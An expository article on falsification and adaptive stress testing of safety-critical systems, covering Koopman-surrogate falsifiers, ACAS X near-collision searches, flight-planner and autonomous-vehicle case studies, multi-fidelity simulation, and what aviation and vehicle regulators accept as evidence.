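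### Why FReaK can't prove safety

*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) describes how FReaK searches for violations using reachability analysis on a learned model. This analysis does not by itself prove that the real system has no violations.

1. Simulate the original system and fit a Koopman model to the data. This kind of model adds many functions of the state as extra variables, so that a linear equation can approximate nonlinear motion.
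2. Calculate the states that the linear model can reach.
3. Write the requirement as a set of linear constraints and yes-or-no choices, and use a solver to find the trajectory with the lowest robustness.
4. Run that trajectory's starting state and input on the original system. If the run violates the requirement, stop.
5. Otherwise, add the new data, fit the model again and repeat.

The method finds violations in few simulations because the solver searches all of the model's trajectories at once. On the 2022 competition's benchmarks, FReaK needed fewer simulations than every competing tool on 16 of 19 requirements. On three requirements, it was the only tool that found violations consistently. But the solver can be slow, because its work grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no choices. *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights* (Bak, Hekal and colleagues,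 2025) replaces the exact problem with an approximation that is easier to solve.

An error in the model can't create a false counterexample, because step 4 tests each candidate on the original system. A negative result has no such check, so the original system may have a violation even if every trajectory of the model meets the requirement. For example, the original system reaches a speed of 120.2 in AT1. If the model's highest speed were 119.5, an error of only 0.6% would hide the violation.

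*Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization* (2021) measured errors of up to a few percent on simulated trajectories of four systems, and left bounds on the error to future work. Small errors on the tested trajectories don't limit the error on others. Some systems, such as those with several separate resting points, are also hard to approximate with a linear model. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) instead uses neural ODEs, which are differential equations with a neural network inside, and symbolic regression, which searches for explicit formulas. The resulting equations are also learned from data, so they need an error bound too.

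If the engineer knew that the model's robustness was never wrong by more than e, they could prove the original system safe by showing that the model's lowest robustness is above e. *Koopman-inspired Implicit Backward Reachable Sets for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2023) bounds the model's error by combining the errors at sampled points with Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the error can change between those points. It uses linear programs to choose a model with a small bound. The bound holds for every state and input in the chosen region. But the engineer has to know valid Lipschitz constants for the original system, and the number of samples again grows exponentially with the dimension.

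## Using falsifiers on aircraft and vehicle systems

Engineers who test aircraft and cars often receive the software as compiled code, so they have no equations to use in a proof. They can still run the software in a simulator and search for failures. In tests of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, a reinforcement learning search found near collisions that random simulation missed in the same computing time, and the developers used the results. When each simulation is slow, searching a faster simulator first can cut the number of slow simulation steps by more than half, but it can miss failures that the faster simulator can't produce. Engineers still have to check each failure on the real system. No known UN or European aviation rule accepts a search that finds no failures as proof of safety on its own.

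### How adaptive stress testing works

If another aircraft turns sharply towards a pilot's own at the last moment, no advice from a collision-avoidance system can prevent the collision. A falsifier that accepts any failure may keep finding such cases. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely failure instead. Their agent controls the disturbances, the parts of the environment that vary by chance, such as the wind or other pilots' manoeuvres. The engineer supplies a model of how likely each disturbance is.

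The agent's reward depends on how the run ends and how likely the disturbances were:

- At every step before the end, the agent gets log p, where p is the probability density of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, the agent gets a constant, R_E.
- If the run ends without a failure, the agent gets −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run stayed from a failure.

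Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. The reward does not increase with the severity of the failure.

R_E has to be large enough for a failing run to score higher than every run without a failure. In the aircraft tests, a failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The miss distance, d, is the distance between them at their closest point. One near collision that the search found had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose natural logarithm is about −40. Aircraft that avoid a near collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so a miss loses at least 100 points if d is in feet. If d is in nautical miles, the same miss loses only 0.016 points, and the agent would score higher by flying an ordinary path and missing unless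 R_E were well above 40.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that finding the most likely failure is useful partly because no other failure can be more likely. This limits the probability of each failing run, but not the total probability of failure. If the most likely failing run has a probability of one in a billion and a million others are about as likely, the total is about one in a thousand. They also warn that the search can settle on a less likely failure and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario.

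#### Searching without seeing the state

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied the collision-avoidance software as compiled code with a hidden internal state. The agent therefore chooses random seeds instead of choosing disturbances directly. A seed fixes the output of the simulator's random number generator, so the same list of seeds always reproduces the same flight. The agent can use this list in place of the hidden state and return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to that point.

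Lee and colleagues search over these lists with a version of Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds that are already in the tree, choosing them by average return plus an exploration bonus.
2. At a point the search has visited N times, add a new random seed if there are fewer than 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds there.
3. On reaching a new point, add it to the tree and finish the run with random seeds.
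4. Update the average returns along the path, and save the run if its total reward is the highest so far.

There are so many possible seeds that, without the limit in step 2, the search would try a new one on every visit and never learn which ones were good. With the limit, the starting point has about 320 seeds after 2,000 runs, and the search has tried each about six times on average.

Neighbouring seeds can produce completely different manoeuvres, so the search can't improve a promising disturbance by changing its seed slightly.

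### Near collisions in ACAS X

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA developed it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes as part of the validation team. Their simulated sensors had no noise, and their simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after five seconds, or three if the instruction changed. The agent controlled how the pilots flew the rest of the time.

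| Test | Starting situations | Search budget for each | Situations with a near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 runs | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 runs | 25 |
| ACAS X fails but TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 runs of both systems | 10 |
| TCAS fails but ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 runs of both systems | 22 |

The researchers compared ACAS X with TCAS by running two simulators with the same seeds. The agent gained R_E if the system under test had a near collision and lost R_E if the other system did.

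With the same computing time, plain Monte Carlo simulation found no near collisions in 100 two-aircraft situations. This baseline may have been needlessly weak because it kept rerunning the same starting situations. A fairer one would also draw new ones. In a separate study of about six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in 0.017% of them. At that rate, 200,000 newly drawn encounters would include about 35 near collisions. The larger study may have modelled pilots and sensors differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

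#### What the developers did with the results

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X development team. In several cases, two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots had responded to an instruction. The pilot of the aircraft that was now lower then climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system told all three to climb at the same rate. The developers already knew about this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it.

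In some other failures, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerates up or down towards another just as they pass. ACAS X could prevent some of these near collisions by intervening earlier, but pilots would then get more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues considered such manoeuvres so rare that the developers had to weigh them against the extra alerts.

RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018, although the system can't prevent every near collision. In large random studies, it had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. Those studies are better evidence than a search of which system is safer, because a search doesn't measure how often each failure happens.

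The search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible in these situations or the search missed one.

### A flight planner and a car at a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied the method to software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the aircraft. The agent chose 12 waypoints between San Francisco and Los Angeles and the wind at each one. A failure was a turn whose reported length didn't match its angle and radius. The software needs a complete flight plan, so the agent got no feedback until it had chosen every waypoint.

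| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random flight plans | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |

The 4,394 failures come from far fewer separate faults. Once the search finds a failure, it looks for likelier versions of it, and some of these differ only slightly. Many failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In another case, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the calculated turn extended about three nautical miles too far.

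The results also don't show that adaptive stress testing finds a first failure sooner. Random flight plans failed about once in 1,000 runs, so random testing had a 6% chance of finding a failure within 61 runs. Repeating each search with many seeds would show whether the early success was luck.

The database routes matter because developers were already using them for testing. With no failures in 5,000 samples, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.06%, but only for routes sampled in the same way. Published routes probably rarely have two waypoints very close together, so finding no failures on them is little evidence that unusual flight plans are safe. Moss and colleagues gave the failures they found to the system's engineers.

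#### Comparing deep learning with tree search

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The agent controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. It therefore chose six numbers per pedestrian at every step, or 600 for one pedestrian over 100 steps.

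The researchers compared tree search over seeds with a neural network that observes the simulator's state and chooses the disturbances directly. They report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. But they multiplied tree search's average step count by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. The figures in the table leave out that factor.

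| Scenario | Tree search, steps in an average run | Deep learning, steps |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the road | 4.9 million | 800,000 |
| One pedestrian starting two metres further back | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Deep learning needed 6 and 16 times fewer steps than tree search in two of the scenarios, but 43 times more in the third. In the third, the pedestrian only had to keep walking normally to be hit, so the network had little to learn. The counts also measure different things, since those for tree search cover the steps needed to find a collision, while those for deep learning appear to cover the steps until the policy converged.

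Deep learning found more likely collisions than tree search did in all three scenarios. Tree search had trouble keeping measurement errors close to zero, and small errors add up over many steps. With two pedestrians, each seed also determined both pedestrians' movements, so tree search couldn't adjust one without changing the other.

In two of the scenarios, the pedestrian caused the collision, for example by turning towards the car. Koren and colleagues say that such collisions don't help the car's designers see what to improve. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility. The remaining scenario revealed a weakness in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

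### Saving expensive simulations

Running the competition's limit of 1,500 simulations would take 62 days if each one lasted an hour. Engineers can reduce this time by adding a second, faster simulator of lower fidelity, which might use longer time steps, simpler physics or fewer vehicles.

#### Transferring failures from a cheaper simulator

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) use the backward algorithm to adapt a failure found in a low-fidelity simulator to a high-fidelity one. They record the disturbances that led to the failure, then train the agent in the high-fidelity simulator, starting from points near the end of the recorded run and gradually moving the starting point back to the beginning.

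Starting near the end of the recorded run makes learning easier because the agent makes only a few choices before finding out whether they worked. The run doesn't have to cause a failure in the slow simulator, since the agent can change the disturbances as it learns.

In several driving tests, the method needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many steps in the slow simulator as a direct search. Those figures leave out the steps in the fast simulator. Suppose a direct search takes a million slow steps, while the method takes 800,000 fast steps and then 441,000 slow steps for the transfer. If a fast step takes a twentieth as long as a slow one, the whole search takes 48% as long as the direct one. If it takes half as long, the whole search takes 84% as long.

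The researchers also found a failure in DriveSim, a detailed driving simulator made by Nvidia. The search took 4,060 steps and ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, the 800,000 steps of deep learning in the crosswalk study would have taken 82 days.

#### Using several simulators in one search

The falsifier in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) combines reinforcement learning with several simulators. It starts with the one that needs the least compute and decides when to switch based on how many samples it has collected. It also adjusts the reward to steer the search away from paths it has already sampled enough.

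Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, choose a simulator for every test. Their optimiser estimates how much each possible test would reveal about the lowest robustness, divides this by the computing time the test needs, and picks the test with the highest ratio. It would pick a low-fidelity test over a high-fidelity one that provided three times as much information but took five times as long. To combine the results, the method assumes that high-fidelity robustness is a constant multiple of low-fidelity robustness, plus a correction learned from data.

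On three small control problems, this method reduced the number of runs of the original simulators by roughly 10% to 24%. But the researchers created the less accurate simulators by adding sensor noise or rounding values, and they assumed that the original simulators took five times as long to run. The experiment therefore didn't measure how much computing time the method would save.

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri later based the costs on measured running times, adjusted for how similar the simulators' outputs were (*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, 2024). They tried two and three levels of fidelity on five systems. The savings below are relative to Bayesian optimisation on the highest-fidelity simulator alone.

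| System | Cost of an expensive run, relative to the cheapest | Saving per real counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | 20.8 | 32% to 50% |
| Lunar lander | 4.5 | 65% to 69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 18% to 26% |
| Merging traffic | 2.6 | 3% to 58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 61% to 70% |

A real counterexample here is one that also violates the requirement in the slower simulator. With the same number of tests, searching only the slower simulator found more real counterexamples than mixing simulators did on every system except the lunar lander. Mixing simulators therefore makes most sense when computing time is the limit and engineers are willing to check some false counterexamples.

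#### Failures that the cheap simulator lacks

In the lunar lander tests, the simulator that needed the least computation had no wind. If a failure happens only in a strong gust, running more windless simulations will not find it. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer likewise warn that some failures in a simulator that needs more computation have no equivalent in one that needs less. In such cases, a transferred search has no earlier failure to start from.

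This also weakens a null result. If half of all possible failures have no equivalent in the low-fidelity simulator, even a search that finds every failure there has a detection power of only 50%. Engineers can reduce the problem by reserving some runs to search the high-fidelity simulator directly, using inputs that don't depend on the low-fidelity results.

### Checking a failure on the real system

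The violation in a counterexample is certain to occur only in the simulator that produced it. The ACAS X simulator, for example, left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots about nearby aircraft before any instruction to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues think real pilots, who receive these alerts, would make sudden dangerous manoeuvres even less often than their model predicts. They also found one near collision that began from positions the aircraft might never reach in practice.

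The size of a simulated violation helps show whether it might also occur in the real car. Under AT1, full throttle takes the simulated car to 120.2 when the limit is 120, so a 0.2% error in the model could account for the violation. If engineers knew that the simulated speed was always within one unit of the real speed, a simulated peak above 121 would establish a violation, but a peak of 120.2 would still need a test on the real car.

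Engineers can check a failure in stages:

1. Replay it in the same simulator and check the result with a separate violation detector.
2. Make small changes to uncertain quantities, such as the car's mass, tyre grip and control delays, and count how often the failure still happens.
3. Repeat the run with the complete software, then with the real control computer connected to the simulator.
4. If it is safe to do so, reproduce the situation on a test track and record the same signals as in the simulation.
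5. If the failure doesn't happen, find the point at which the recorded and simulated signals start to differ.

The flight planner shows why step 3 matters. Moss and colleagues tested only the part that calculates the path. To learn how its errors affect a flight, engineers would have to rerun each failing case on the full flight management system, including the guidance software and a model of the aircraft.

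A track test can miss a real failure because engineers can't reproduce every disturbance exactly. If small timing differences make the failure happen in only 10% of attempts, ten attempts have a 35% chance of missing it. If the signals instead reveal an error in the model, the engineers should correct it and repeat the search. The same error may also have hidden other failures and made an earlier null result misleading.

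### What regulators accept as evidence

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems don't pose an unreasonable safety risk. They do this through a safety case (an argument supported by evidence), a safety management system and continued monitoring of vehicles on the road.

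Simulation can contribute to this evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed global technical regulation, which requires virtual, track and real-world testing. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, so a manufacturer that relies on a falsifier would also have to show that its simulator meets them. The forum has drafted guidance on how to do this, which GlobalAutoRegs says adds no new obligations.

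A manufacturer could include a null result in its safety case, but it couldn't get approval just by running a prescribed search and finding nothing. At the forum's March 2026 session, Japan's representative explained that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

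The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. The agency's announcement, reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, describes the proposal as technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA opened a three-month consultation and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the guidance to specific areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference concern the safe use of AI in aviation, which is a separate question from whether a learned search is acceptable evidence about other software.

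Moss and colleagues distinguish between testing the flight planner during development and testing it for certification. The final certification tests follow DO-178C, RTCA's standard for aircraft software, and check the system against its written requirements. They propose using adaptive stress testing in addition to these tests, to help developers find failures that the requirements don't cover.
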